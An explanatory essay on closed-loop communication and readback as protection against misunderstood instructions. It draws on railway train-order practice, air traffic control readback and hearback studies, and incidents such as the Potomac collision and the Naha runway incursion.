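# Closed-loop communication and readback as defenses against misunderstood instructions

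## How instructions are misunderstood and what it means to close the loop

In closed-loop communication, a requester gives an instruction, the receiver restates it, and the requester confirms or corrects the restatement. The receiver acts only after the requester confirms it. Pilots do this with air traffic controllers, nurses do it with physicians who give orders by telephone, and soldiers and nuclear plant operators have their own versions. StatPearls, a medical reference work, traces the clinical form to military radio. Either the requester or the receiver may be a person or a system, such as an AI agent (a language model that takes actions with tools, over several steps, to complete a task).

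An instruction can change at any of several stages between the requester's intention and the receiver's action. Closed-loop communication protects some of these stages well and others hardly at all.

### From intention to action

Suppose a supervisor at a waterworks wants a technician to close valve 15 on the north main before a repair crew opens the pipe. She gives the instruction by radio.

She may say the wrong thing, for example by reading "sixteen" from the next line of the work order. If a technician repeats this accurately, she will catch the mistake only if she compares his reply with what she meant, not with what she said. Railway dispatchers ran a similar risk when they wrote separate, differently worded orders to two trains that were to meet. Anderson, in *The Train Wire*, a manual of train dispatching first issued in 1883, called this method fatally defective because a dispatcher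 could inadvertently give the two crews different meeting places. His remedy was to send both crews the same order, word for word.

Words can also get lost or change on the way. The technician hears "fifty" for "fifteen", or another transmission on the same frequency drowns out the number. Writing does not remove the problem. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches closed-loop communication to clinical teams. Its *Tool: Check-Back* notes that people may not read emails and text messages promptly, and that a typing error or autocorrect can change a message's meaning.

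The wrong person may take the message, as when two technicians share a channel and the one at the south main answers a call meant for the other. StatPearls warns that in emergency teams, too many calls addressed to nobody in particular can cause confusion instead of action. On the railways, a station operator could hand an accurate order to the wrong crew. *Train Order Signals*, a history of the American system, describes how operators guarded against this. The operator kept the stop signal up and gave each arriving train a card addressed to the train he thought it was, and the crew had to check that the card matched their train.

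The technician may also hear every word correctly but misunderstand the instruction. If his drawings are older than the supervisor's and number the valves differently, both would say "valve fifteen, north main" but mean different valves.

Finally, he may understand the instruction perfectly and still slip, for example by turning the wrong one of two valves that sit side by side. Nothing said over the radio beforehand could have revealed this error, because he had not yet made it.

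All of these except the supervisor's own mistake fall into one class in STAMP, the accident model in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. In this class, the command is safe but the controlled process does not carry it out, for instance because of a flaw in transmission. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of slides on STAMP's hazard analysis, lists commands that are sent but not received and commands that are received but ignored.

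### The steps of the loop

With the loop in place, the exchange at the waterworks might go like this. The supervisor calls, "Ortiz, this is control. Close valve fifteen on the north main." Ortiz answers, "Close valve fifty on the north main." The supervisor says, "Wrong. Close valve one-five, north main." Ortiz repeats, "Close valve one-five, north main," and the supervisor replies, "Correct." Ten minutes later Ortiz calls again, "Valve one-five, north main, is closed."

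The first call is the instruction. It opens with the receiver's name to establish who should listen before any content goes out. A US Department of Energy standard for plant operators, DOE (1992), makes this a separate step. The parties establish contact and identify themselves before the requester transmits the message.

Ortiz's first reply is a readback, the receiver's repetition of the critical content. Because it differs in substance from the instruction, it is a readback error. The supervisor then performs the hearback, which means checking the readback against what she meant. She does this silently, so Ortiz cannot tell whether she is listening closely or picking up another phone. If she lets the error pass, she commits a hearback error.

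By saying "Wrong" or "Correct" aloud, she tells Ortiz the result of the check. If she said nothing, Ortiz wouldn't know whether she agreed, was distracted or had a dead radio, so strict procedures require the receiver to wait for confirmation before acting. A correction needs its own readback, because Ortiz can mishear it as easily as the original instruction.

The report of completion comes after the action. It lets the supervisor send in the repair crew and gives her a last chance to notice a wrong valve number. But it rests on what Ortiz believes he did, so if he has turned the neighbouring valve by mistake, he will report success in good faith. A pressure reading from the main would be better evidence.

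Not everyone who uses the term means all of this. In the StatPearls description, the receiver acknowledges the message and asks for clarification if necessary. In AHRQ's stricter examples, a nurse who takes a telephone order for amoxicillin reads back the drug, the dose, the interval and the number of days, and the physician says "Correct". A team could therefore meet the StatPearls description without reading the order back.

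### Early use in railway train orders

American railways developed a complete version of the loop in the nineteenth century. Most of their lines had a single track, and trains travelling in opposite directions passed each other at stations fixed by the timetable. When one train ran late, the other had to wait for it. The telegraph let a dispatcher change the meeting point, but if only one crew got the message, the trains could collide.

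RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More Flexible Train Order Operation* dates the first telegraphed train order to 1851, when Charles Minot, superintendent of the Erie Railroad, had an eastbound train held at a station ahead so that his own could go on. Scientific American's *How Trains are Moved by Telegraphic Signals*, printed in 1869, puts the event in 1850 and names a different station. In that account, the agent there replied that he fully understood the order and would do as directed. This reply acknowledged the order but contained no detail that Minot could have checked. His engine driver refused to move the train on the strength of it, so Minot drove it himself.

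By 1869 the crew also had to say how they understood an order. The order ended with a number code meaning "How do you understand?", and the crew had to answer "I understand I am to", followed by the station they would run to and the train they could disregard. They started only after word came back that all was right.

On its face, the question called for the crew to state their own understanding of the order. Looking back some years later, Anderson thought the answer had usually been a word-for-word copy. He doubted that conductors and engine drivers always wrote it themselves, and noted that some railways let the telegraph operator do it for them. He preferred open repetition. Under Rule 509 of the code that American railway managers adopted in October 1887, the operator wrote the order down and immediately repeated it from the same sheet the crew would receive, while the other operators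 concerned listened for mistakes. Some dispatching offices underscored each word of the original as it was repeated, which Anderson commended because it kept the checker's attention from wandering. The dispatcher then sent "O K", the crew signed, and the order took effect only when the dispatcher answered the signatures with "complete". If the line failed before the operator had acknowledged the "O K", the order was treated as if it had never been sent.

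The insistence on reading from the sheet was meant to catch errors in writing down the instruction. Anderson knew of an operator who heard the name of a meeting place correctly, wrote down a different one, and then repeated the correct name to the dispatcher. The readback was correct, but the crew's written copy would have been wrong. A readback gives protection only if it comes from the same record or memory that will guide the action.

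People already disagreed about how many such steps were worth the time. Anderson defended the signatures, arguing that men who had to sign would not grab an order and run. *Train Order Signals* holds that signed orders were no more reliable than orders the operator handed up to a moving train, and that they took a quarter to half an hour each. Neither source gives accident counts, so the railway record is weak evidence of how well each step worked, though it is good evidence of how careful people reasoned about the loop.

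### Kinds of confirmation

People often treat different replies as equivalent because each sounds like "I understand". An acknowledgement such as "roger" shows that a message arrived, but it doesn't let the requester check what was heard against what they meant. A technician who misheard a number as "fifty" can still say "roger" with complete confidence.

In a verbatim readback, the receiver repeats the instruction word for word. This works well for numbers, names and directions, where a small difference in sound can lead to a very different action. It is a poor way to catch misunderstandings of meaning, because a receiver can repeat a phrase they have misunderstood or barely taken in.

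In a paraphrase, the receiver restates the content in their own words, such as "I'll shut the water off upstream of the repair." If Ortiz has the wrong valve in mind, describing its position may reveal the mistake when repeating its number would not. But the paraphrase is less precise because it drops the valve number, and the supervisor has to judge whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. HPOG's *Three-Way Communication*, guidance from an oil and gas industry group, therefore calls for the receiver to paraphrase the message as a whole but repeat everything about equipment exactly as the requester said it.

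A receiver asks a clarifying question to settle a doubt he already has, such as "Is that fifteen on the old drawings or the new ones?" It can remove an ambiguity that repetition would not. But the receiver has to suspect the ambiguity first, and if Ortiz does not know that newer drawings exist, he will not think to ask which set is meant.

In a backbrief, a military practice, a subordinate tells the commander how he or she plans to carry out an order. Ortiz would say that he will close the valve by hand, hang a warning tag on it and check that the pressure at the repair site has fallen. A backbrief can reveal that the subordinate has misunderstood the purpose of the order, or has understood it but chosen a method that won't work. It takes longer than the other forms, and a persuasive plan may still contain the wrong valve number, so the subordinate still needs to read back the critical details.

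### How much the loop can catch

For the loop to catch a misunderstanding, four things have to happen in order. The receiver restates the instruction; call the probability of this *r*. The misunderstanding shows in the restatement (*s*). The requester notices it (*n*). The correction reaches the receiver before the action (*c*). The share of misunderstandings caught is then

share caught = *r* × *s* × *n* × *c*

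Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. For example, *n* is the proportion of misunderstandings that requesters notice, counting only those that receivers have restated and that can be heard in the restatement. The product is therefore exact even if the steps do not fail independently.

If the four steps of the loop worked 90%, 80%, 70% and 95% of the time (illustrative values, not measurements), the loop would still miss more than half of misunderstandings, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 is about 0.48.

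| Condition | Illustrative value | Misunderstandings lost at this step, per 1,000 | Share caught if this value rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver restates (*r*) | 0.90 | 100 | 0.53 |
| Misunderstanding shows (*s*) | 0.80 | 180 | 0.60 |
| Requester notices (*n*) | 0.70 | 216 | 0.68 |
| Correction arrives in time (*c*) | 0.95 | 25 | 0.50 |

Here effort is best spent on the requester's attention. If every receiver read back every instruction, the share caught would rise from 0.48 to 0.53, while perfect hearback would raise it to 0.68. Small improvements follow the same pattern, since an extra tenth on *n* brings the total to 0.55, against 0.54 for a tenth on *s* and 0.53 for a tenth on *r*. A gain of a given size always raises the total most when it is made to the lowest factor, because the product of the other three is then largest. Priorities can change if some factors are easier to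 improve than others. A rule that holds the train until "complete" arrives pushes *c* close to 1 but causes some delay, whereas no rule can make a tired dispatcher attentive, though underscoring each word may help.

The value of *s* needs care because it averages over different kinds of error. Suppose that four fifths of the misunderstandings at the waterworks are misheard numbers and one fifth are misunderstood meanings. If verbatim readback exposed every misheard number but no misunderstood meanings, *s* would be 0.8. Raising it would require another kind of confirmation, such as a paraphrase or a backbrief, rather than clearer diction. The formula also leaves out how often misunderstandings occur. If receivers misunderstand ten instructions in a thousand, a loop with the values above leaves about five of them uncorrected.

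Correcting a misunderstanding does not always prevent an accident, because the receiver must still carry out the agreed instruction. On 25 February 2025, a ground controller at Chicago Midway airport told the crew of a business jet to hold short of Runway 31C, which means to stop before entering it. AVweb's *Updated: Southwest In Near-Collision With Bizjet At Chicago Midway* reports that the crew read back that they would cross the runway, the controller corrected them, and they then read back the instruction correctly. All four conditions had held, but the jet still taxied onto the runway in front of a landing Southwest Airlines Boeing 737, whose crew broke off the landing at the last moment. AVweb's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report On Midway Near-Collision* reports, from the investigators' first findings, that the jet's pilots believed they were crossing a different runway. Sun glare had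 impaired their view, and when the controller tried to tell them to hold short, a transmission from another aircraft blocked the call.

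## Readback in air traffic control

When the Midway crew read back their instruction to hold short, they followed one of the few readback rules that US controllers must always enforce. US controllers may accept a bare acknowledgement of many other instructions, while international rules require readbacks for a much longer list of instructions. Studies of recorded radio traffic have found that pilots seldom read an instruction back incorrectly but often leave out part of it or do not read it back at all.

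### What pilots must read back

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sets the readback rule in Annex 11 to its founding convention and repeats it in Doc 4444, its manual of air traffic procedures. A clearance is a controller's authorization to proceed under stated conditions. Pilots must always read back route clearances and any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross, taxi on or backtrack on a runway. They must also read back the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, altitudes, headings and speeds. For everything else, as *Read-back or Hear-back* restates the annex, pilots may either read back or acknowledge, but an acknowledgement must make clear that they have understood and will comply. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once.

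In the United States, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Order JO 7110.65 requires controllers to get an acknowledgement of every clearance and instruction, check whatever pilots read back, and obtain a readback of hold-short instructions. These rules are in the order's radio section, in the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*. The Aeronautical Information Manual advises airborne pilots to read back altitudes, assigned headings and runway assignments. AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back* notes that the manual is not regulation, although failure to follow it has counted against pilots in actions over their certificates. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.123, does require a pilot who is uncertain about a clearance to ask for clarification immediately.

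A pilot who answers a climb instruction with "roger" breaks the ICAO standard, but in American airspace only goes against a recommendation. An older version of the FAA order listed "Wilco" and "Roger" among the acceptable replies.

### Why "roger" is not enough

*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) describes cases in which a bare acknowledgement hid a misunderstanding. The cases come from voluntary reports by pilots and controllers to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US incident-reporting programme. In one, a first officer asked to fly directly to a navigation point. The controller refused with "unable, direct", which the captain heard as "when able, direct". The first officer replied with only the flight number. If he had read back the supposed permission, the controller would have heard the mistake at once.

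A bare number can be almost as uninformative. Another controller told a pilot to turn left to heading 270, and the pilot answered "Roger 270". The controller then gave a second aircraft the same heading, and its pilot replied that he was leaving 310 for 270. The controller took both numbers for headings, but the pilot meant flight levels, which are altitudes in hundreds of feet. He left 31,000 feet for 27,000, and the aircraft lost its required separation from other traffic.

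Standard phrasing helps prevent a heading from being mistaken for an altitude by attaching a label to each number. The labels distinguish "fly heading two seven zero" from "descend and maintain flight level two seven zero", and a pilot who confuses the two will read back the wrong label. Pilots and controllers also say most digits singly, so 17,000 feet is "one seven thousand", and pronounce nine as "niner" to distinguish it from "five". Because the wording hardly varies, a controller knows what should come next and notices a wrong word more easily than in free conversation.

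Investigators and regulators paid closer attention to standard phraseology after the Tenerife runway collision of 1977. Standard phraseology has limits, and the FAA's *Section 2. Radio Communications Phraseology* tells pilots to avoid slang but also to use whatever words they need when concise phrasing is not enough.

### One clearance, element by element

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) gives a real example from the control of aircraft between airports. The controller gave the crew of an airliner, disguised in the transcript as Air Carrier 1-92, three things to remember.

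| Element | Controller's words | Pilot's readback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | "descend and maintain one seven thousand" | "down one seven thousand" | Correct |
| Altimeter setting | "City X altimeter two niner niner seven" | "City X two nine seven seven" | One digit wrong |
| Speed | "maintain 200 knots for spacing" | "300 knots for spacing" | One digit wrong |

The altitude came back intact. "Down" is not the standard term, but it identifies the number as an altitude and gives the direction.

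The altimeter setting is the local air pressure, which the crew dial into the altimeter so that it shows the right height. The pilot read back 29.77 inches of mercury instead of 29.97. An inch of mercury corresponds to roughly 1,000 feet, so an aircraft with that setting would fly about 200 feet higher than its altimeter showed. The pilot also left out the word "altimeter", so the controller could recognize the number as an altimeter setting only from the place name and the number's familiar form.

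The speed error mattered more than the altimeter error. The controller wanted 200 knots to keep the airliner away from other traffic. If the aircraft ahead were flying at 200 knots and this one at 300, the gap would shrink by about 1.7 nautical miles a minute. The controller could hear both mistakes because the pilot had repeated the figures. The controller corrected the altimeter setting but missed the speed.

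Cardosi counts three elements in this clearance, where an element is a piece of new information that the pilot must understand and remember. The call sign does not count because the pilot doesn't need to remember it as part of the clearance. "Descend" does not count either, because an aircraft above 17,000 feet can reach that altitude only by descending. But "turn left heading 090" has two elements, because a pilot could remember the heading and turn the wrong way.

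### How often readbacks are wrong

Cardosi found 27 errors in 3,576 clearances, or 0.8%, on 47 hours of tape from eight en route centres. Eleven concerned a new radio frequency. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, used much the same method at ten airport towers and found 19 errors in 8,444 messages, or 0.2%. Seven involved taxi instructions, and five were mix-ups between parallel left and right runways. In one of those five, a controller changed a crew's runway to one six left, but the pilot read back a clearance to land on one six right, which he had evidently been expecting.

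Readback errors look rarer in tower communications partly because pilots read back fewer of the messages. They gave a full or partial readback to 65% of tower messages, compared with 83% of en route clearances. Per readback, rather than per message, the error rate is about 0.35% for towers and 0.9% en route, so a real difference probably remains. Even low rates can produce regular errors on a busy frequency. Cardosi and colleagues reported close to one readback error an hour on each frequency across all the kinds of control they had studied.

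A later study seems to contradict all this. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) examined 51 hours of en route tape from 2006 and judged about 71% of pilots' responses faulty. Pilots omitted something in 67.4% of responses and made readback errors, in which they substituted or transposed something, in 4.0%.

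| | Cardosi, en route | Cardosi, towers | Prinzo and colleagues, en route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages analysed | 3,576 | 8,444 | 4,261 |
| Full readback | 71% | 28% | 81% |
| Partial readback | 12% | 37% | 8% |
| Acknowledgement only | 6% | 27%, plus 7% microphone clicks | 3% |
| Readback errors | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Omissions | Not counted as errors | Not counted as errors | 67.4% |

The omissions largely result from the counting rules. In both earlier studies, an error meant that the pilot read back something different from what the controller said, such as another number, direction or place. If the pilot left out an item, the readback counted as partial rather than wrong. Prinzo and colleagues compared every digit and every "anchor word", such as "climb", "heading" or "point", and recorded an omission if any was missing. If a controller says "climb and maintain one two thousand"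 and the pilot answers "one two", they record an omission, whereas the number would not count as an error under the earlier method.

Their measure of complexity is just as fine-grained. Air Carrier 1-92 received a speed, an altitude and an altimeter setting. They gave a clearance containing the same three items a complexity score of 14, whereas it has three elements by the earlier method.

Since pilots gave full readbacks to 81% of messages, most of the responses with omissions must have covered every instruction and dropped only a word or digit within one. The 67.4% omission rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often pilots misunderstand. Dropping a word can still be dangerous, as when heading 270 was confused with flight level 270.

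The counting rules explain less of the gap between 4.0% and 0.8%, because both figures are meant to measure wrong content. Some of the gap comes from slang, since Prinzo and colleagues counted as readback errors a few replies such as "nineteen zip" for the frequency 119.0, which an American controller would probably understand. They had also asked for tapes with heavy international traffic, while nearly half of the en route hours in the earlier study came from periods of moderate workload. The two studies do not show how much each difference contributed, so they do not show that pilots had become less accurate. Full readbacks had become more common.

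### Message length and speaking rate

In the 1993 en route sample, the error rate doubled from 0.7% for clearances with three elements to 1.4% for those with four. Clearances with five or more elements made up only 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors, an error rate of between 4% and 5%.

The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on three errors in each group. The evidence for the longest clearances is stronger. When Cardosi counted pilots' requests for a repeat along with readback errors, 8% of clearances with five or more elements led to one or the other, compared with 1% to 3% of shorter ones, a statistically significant difference.

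Message length had little effect in the towers. Messages with nine or more elements produced no readback errors, although pilots read back 80% of them at least in part. Cardosi attributes this to familiarity. Near an airport, pilots can often predict a long message from standard procedures, the recorded airport information and what the controller has just told other aircraft. They can also group related items, such as a series of taxiways along a known route. Long messages seem to cause trouble when the pilot does not expect them.

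Prinzo and colleagues found that readback errors became more common once a message covered two or more topics, such as an altitude and a speed. Their complexity score, which rises with every extra digit and anchor word, had a significant effect on omissions but not on readback errors. This suggests that controllers can reduce readback errors more by removing a topic from a message than by trimming words within a topic.

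Laboratory work, which lets researchers control what pilots hear, supports the field studies. In an experiment described by the Flight Safety Foundation (1998), Judith Bürki-Cohen played recorded clearances to airline pilots with at least 3,000 hours of flight time. The more information a clearance contained, the more often the pilots read it back incompletely or incorrectly, or asked for a repeat.

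Cardosi and colleagues also report a result on speaking rate, which Bürki-Cohen gave them in a personal communication. When one controller delivered the same complex clearances at two speeds, 5% led to a readback error or a request for a repeat at 156 words a minute, and 12% did at 210. A newscaster speaks at about 180. Without the number of pilots or trials, it is hard to say how precise these percentages are. They also combine errors with requests for repeats, which are a safe way to deal with doubt.

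Controllers still have a reason to speak quickly. A 30-word message takes about 11.5 seconds at the slower rate and 8.6 at the faster one. Even if every failure requires a complete second transmission, the averages rise only to about 12.1 and 9.6 seconds, so speaking quickly still saves airtime. The main reason to slow down is therefore to reduce the errors that nobody catches.

Cardosi therefore recommends at most four pieces of information in an unexpected en route transmission, and two short transmissions instead of one long one. Prinzo and colleagues recommend that controllers cover no more than three topics per transmission, send route clearances separately, and repeat the names of navigation points, spelling them if necessary. However, each extra transmission needs its own reply, and pilots tend to drop replies when the frequency is crowded.

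### Missing readbacks

An error rate taken from tapes includes only misunderstandings that showed in what somebody said. If a pilot mishears an altitude and says "roger", the tape sounds normal. The researchers also listened to each frequency an hour at a time without following flights onward, so they would usually have missed the consequences of a misunderstanding.

The share of messages that pilots read back is a rough estimate of *r*, the probability that a receiver restates a misunderstood instruction. If pilots who have misunderstood read back as often as other pilots, *r* for a full readback would be about 0.7 on the 1993 en route tapes and 0.3 in the towers. They may read back less often, however, because a pilot who is sure the instruction was the expected one may see no reason to repeat it.

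Cardosi and colleagues identified 407 communication errors in 386 incident reports from 1991 to 1996, and in 25% of them the pilot had given no readback. In 29% of the errors without a readback, the pilot heard what he or she expected to hear and then did something other than what the controller had instructed. Crowded frequencies made a timely readback impossible in another 8%, and in 3% the controller had issued a string of instructions to different aircraft without pausing for replies. Nearly a third of the errors without a readback ended with an aircraft at the wrong altitude, and the same share ended with an aircraft on a runway where it should not have been.

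These proportions cover only events that people chose to report. Pilots and controllers rarely report a misunderstanding that they cleared up on the spot, so the 25% is not the share of all communication errors that involve a missing readback. It does show that missing readbacks recur in events serious enough to report.

If a pilot also leaves out the call sign, the controller may not know which aircraft has accepted the instruction. On the en route tapes, pilots gave their complete call sign in only 58% of the erroneous readbacks. On one of the tower tapes, two flights of the same airline, numbered 218 and 1018, were approaching the same runway when the wrong one accepted a clearance to land.

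### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), confirms that the helicopter crew missed part of an instruction and did not repeat that part in their reply.

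Part of a radio message was first lost about two minutes before the collision. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet and said that it was "circling" to runway 33, a path that would take it across their route. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording because of poor radio reception. The instructor pilot, who was handling the radio, answered that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning that the crew would keep clear of the jet by watching it. The controller agreed, and he could not have known from the reply that a word had been lost.

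Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. At that moment, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "two five pass behind that" ("two five" was part of the helicopter's call sign). The instructor pilot replied that he had the aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation, and the controller answered "vis separation".

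The crew never received the words "pass behind", and the absence of those words from their reply was the only available sign that the instruction had not arrived. No system in use alerts controllers when two transmissions overlap, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA introduce one. But a missing readback works as a warning only where readbacks are routine. Crews and controllers at this airport were used to a quick "in sight" followed by a quick approval, and the reply fitted that pattern.

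Demanding a readback probably would not have saved the two aircraft. Fifteen seconds remained before the collision when the instructor pilot answered, and he had probably identified the wrong airplane, so he might have repeated "pass behind" correctly without knowing which jet to avoid. The NTSB concluded that the controller should have issued safety alerts to both crews, with instructions to climb, descend or turn. Its statement of probable cause, which does not mention the missing readback, begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation.

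## Whether the requester notices a wrong readback

A wrong readback helps only if the controller notices the error and corrects it in time. In the formula for the share of misunderstandings caught, *n* is the probability that the requester notices an error the receiver has voiced. Researchers cannot observe noticing directly on a tape, so they count corrections instead. They classify any readback error the controller leaves uncorrected as a hearback error, whether the controller missed it or heard it and let it go.

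### How often errors go uncorrected

On the 1993 en route tapes, controllers failed to correct 3 of 27 readback errors, or 11%. In one, Air Carrier 1-92 read back the wrong speed, and another involved a radio frequency. In the third, a controller told a crew to descend to 12,000 feet and the pilot read back "two thousand". The controller next gave the local altimeter setting.

Cardosi found that tower controllers did worse, leaving 7 of 19 errors (37%) uncorrected, mostly in taxi instructions. One controller cleared a pilot to take off from runway 12 and turn to heading 135. The pilot read back heading "one two zero", apparently carrying the runway number into the heading. The controller missed this and later had to correct the aircraft's course.

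A companion study from 1996 covered approach control, which guides aircraft between the en route centres and the airport. Controllers there left 32 of 81 errors uncorrected. Cardosi also cites a 1993 approach-control study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, in which controllers corrected only half of the errors.

| Tapes | Readback errors | Uncorrected | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
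| En route, 1993 | 27 | 3 | 11% | 2% to 29% |
| Towers, 1994 | 19 | 7 | 37% | 16% to 62% |
| Approach control, 1996 | 81 | 32 | 40% | 29% to 51% |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count. For towers, the true share could be anywhere from one error in six to more than half. The gap between en route and tower controllers may be due to chance. If both groups missed errors at the same underlying rate, samples this small would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The intervals are also too narrow if some controllers are much worse listeners than others, because errors from the same controller are not independent.

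These rates are based on so few errors that a single scoring decision can change them. One tower controller told a pilot to cross runway 29 Left, and the pilot read back 29 Right, the runway on which he had just landed. The controller did not react. Cardosi treated the reply as a slip of the tongue and left it out of both counts. Including it would raise the tower figure to 8 of 20, or 40%.

### Where the figure of 92% comes from

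*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a much higher figure, a hearback error rate of 92% in a later approach-control study. The paper comes from the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the FAA, and is about software that would detect wrong readbacks.

The 92% comes from Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*. They analysed about 50 hours of tape from five of the busiest US approach-control facilities, recorded in 2003 and 2004. Controllers left 665 of 723 readback errors uncorrected. As in their later en route study, however, the researchers applied a strict standard, and nearly two thirds of the errors were omissions.

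| What the pilot did | Errors | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 461 | 8 | 98% |
| Gave a wrong number | 128 | 38 | 70% |
| Read back one kind of information as another | 56 | 3 | 95% |
| Replaced a standard word | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| Made another substitution or transposition | 28 | 7 | 75% |

Many of the omissions could hardly have misled anyone. If a controller assigns 170 knots and the pilot answers "seventy knots", the controller knows that an airliner cannot fly that slowly, so correcting the reply would only take up airtime.

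Omissions do not explain the whole gap. Controllers left 70% of wrong numbers uncorrected (confidence interval 62% to 78%), and wrong numbers are the closest match to what the earlier studies counted. They corrected 17 of 42 wrong frequencies, 4 of 13 wrong altitudes, 5 of 21 wrong speeds and 6 of 32 wrong headings.

The result is similar under a looser standard. When Prinzo and colleagues excused partial numbers and some missing words, the readback error rate fell from 6% to 1.3%, or about 145 errors in the 11,159 exchanges they scored. Controllers made only 58 corrections in total, so even if every correction addressed one of these errors, about 60% of the errors went uncorrected, still well above the 40% in 1996.

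Part of the remaining difference may come from workload. The 2006 study used only periods of heavy traffic, while half of the 1996 hours came from moderate periods. Controllers may also have decided that some errors did not matter. Prinzo and colleagues report that researchers sitting beside controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after a faulty readback. Controllers can see on radar whether an aircraft is levelling off or turning as instructed, so they can wait and step in later. The 92% therefore includes both errors that controllers missed and errors they chose to let pass, and the tapes do not show which were which.

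### Why controllers miss errors

A controller listening to a readback already knows what the pilot should say. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, a study by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, warns controllers that their expectations may affect what they hear. It also calls for more emphasis on hearback in their training.

Standard phrasing helps a controller notice a word that is out of place, but it helps less with a wrong number in the right place. On one of the 1996 approach-control tapes, a controller assigned heading 310 and a speed of 210 knots. The pilot answered "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller did not correct him. Both numbers were familiar, both ended in "ten", and the reply had the expected rhythm. Because roughly 99 readbacks in 100 are correct, a controller who stops comparing them closely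 with the instructions will seldom discover the lapse.

Controllers also have to listen to readbacks while doing other work, such as watching other aircraft or planning the next call. Cardosi and colleagues list high controller workload, similar call signs and pilots' expectations as the three most common contributors to the communication errors in their incident reports. They advise controllers to check each readback against the notes on the flight strip, the controller's written record for that flight. Like the railway dispatcher's underscoring, this gives the listener something to do with each item and lets them compare it with a record instead of relying on memory.

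Similar call signs cause a different problem, because the wrong crew can read an instruction back perfectly. Prinzo and colleagues describe a case in which a controller gave an altitude to flight 283 and the crew of flight 253, from another airline, accepted it. The controller noticed and corrected them at once. In another case, a crew took a frequency change meant for a different flight of the same airline. The pilot switched frequencies before the controller could respond, and so could not hear a correction. That failure falls under *c*, the chance that a correction arrives in time, rather than *n*.

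Mismatched call signs are nearly always false alarms, which gives controllers some reason to pay little attention to them and makes a real error easy to ignore. Cardosi found 81 cases on the tower tapes in which the pilot replied with a different call sign from the controller's. There was evidence in only one case that the other call sign belonged to another aircraft on the frequency. About half of the mismatches went uncorrected, and none led to a problem.

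Pilots sometimes rely on the controller to catch mistakes more than these figures justify. Cardosi notes that some pilots who are unsure of a clearance read back what they think they heard, hope the controller will correct any mistake, and treat silence as agreement.

### The runway incident at Naha

Silence misled a crew at Naha Airport in Japan on 5 July 2012. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2015) reconstructs the event from radio, radar and flight data recordings. A China Eastern Airlines Airbus A319 with 27 people on board was taxiing for departure. An AirAsia Japan Airbus A320 on a test flight, with 38 people on board, had clearance to land on the same runway.

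| Time | Event | Arriving aircraft's distance from the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 13:23:23 | The tower controller tells B2332 to hold short of runway 18 and report when ready | Not given |
| 13:23:30 | B2332 replies with an unintelligible sound, then "Runway One Eight, report ready" | 3.5 nautical miles |
| About 13:23:50 | B2332 crosses the line where it should have stopped | 2.7 nautical miles |
| 13:23:58 | B2332, now on the runway, reports ready for departure | Not given |
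| 13:24:01 | The controller tells B2332 to stand by and the arriving aircraft to break off its landing | 2.1 nautical miles |

The crew believed the controller had said "line up and wait", which means to enter the runway and stop there. A third pilot, who was handling the radio from the rear seat, passed this version on to the two pilots in front. They had also been listening, and neither objected. All three later told investigators that the tower had not corrected the readback, and the captain and first officer gave this as a reason for entering the runway.

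In the intelligible part of the readback, the crew mentioned runway 18 and agreed to report ready, as they would have whether told to hold short or to line up. The words that distinguished the two instructions were missing or unintelligible.

The controller was listening over a loudspeaker instead of a headset, and she assumed that the crew had repeated her instruction correctly. The Japan Transport Safety Board judged it somewhat likely that the loudspeaker, the unclear readback and her assumption all contributed to her missing the error. It also judged it somewhat likely that noise in her original transmission contributed to the crew's mishearing.

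Six minutes earlier, a ground controller had told the same crew that a readback was correct. If the tower controller had always done this too, her silence would have been a warning. But a rule requiring her to say "correct" might not have prevented the incident, because she already believed the readback was right and could have confirmed it. She had about 20 seconds before the aircraft crossed the line. A stricter rule would have served better by requiring controllers to treat an unintelligible "hold short" as a missing readback and ask for it again.

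### When the readback repeats the controller's mistake

At Naha the controller gave the right instruction. A controller can also give a wrong one, like the waterworks supervisor who read out the wrong valve number, and the pilot may then repeat it accurately.

Cardosi and colleagues say a controller makes a type II hearback error when he or she fails to notice his or her own mistake in a correct readback, or does not correct a critical mistake in a pilot's stated intention. Type II errors made up 18% of the communication errors in their incident reports, while wrong readbacks that controllers failed to correct made up 47%.

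The tape studies would miss most type II errors. Their analysts compared what the pilot said with what the controller had said, so if a controller gave a wrong altitude and the pilot repeated it accurately, they would count the readback as correct. The rates of 11%, 37% and 40% therefore leave out most of these hearback failures.

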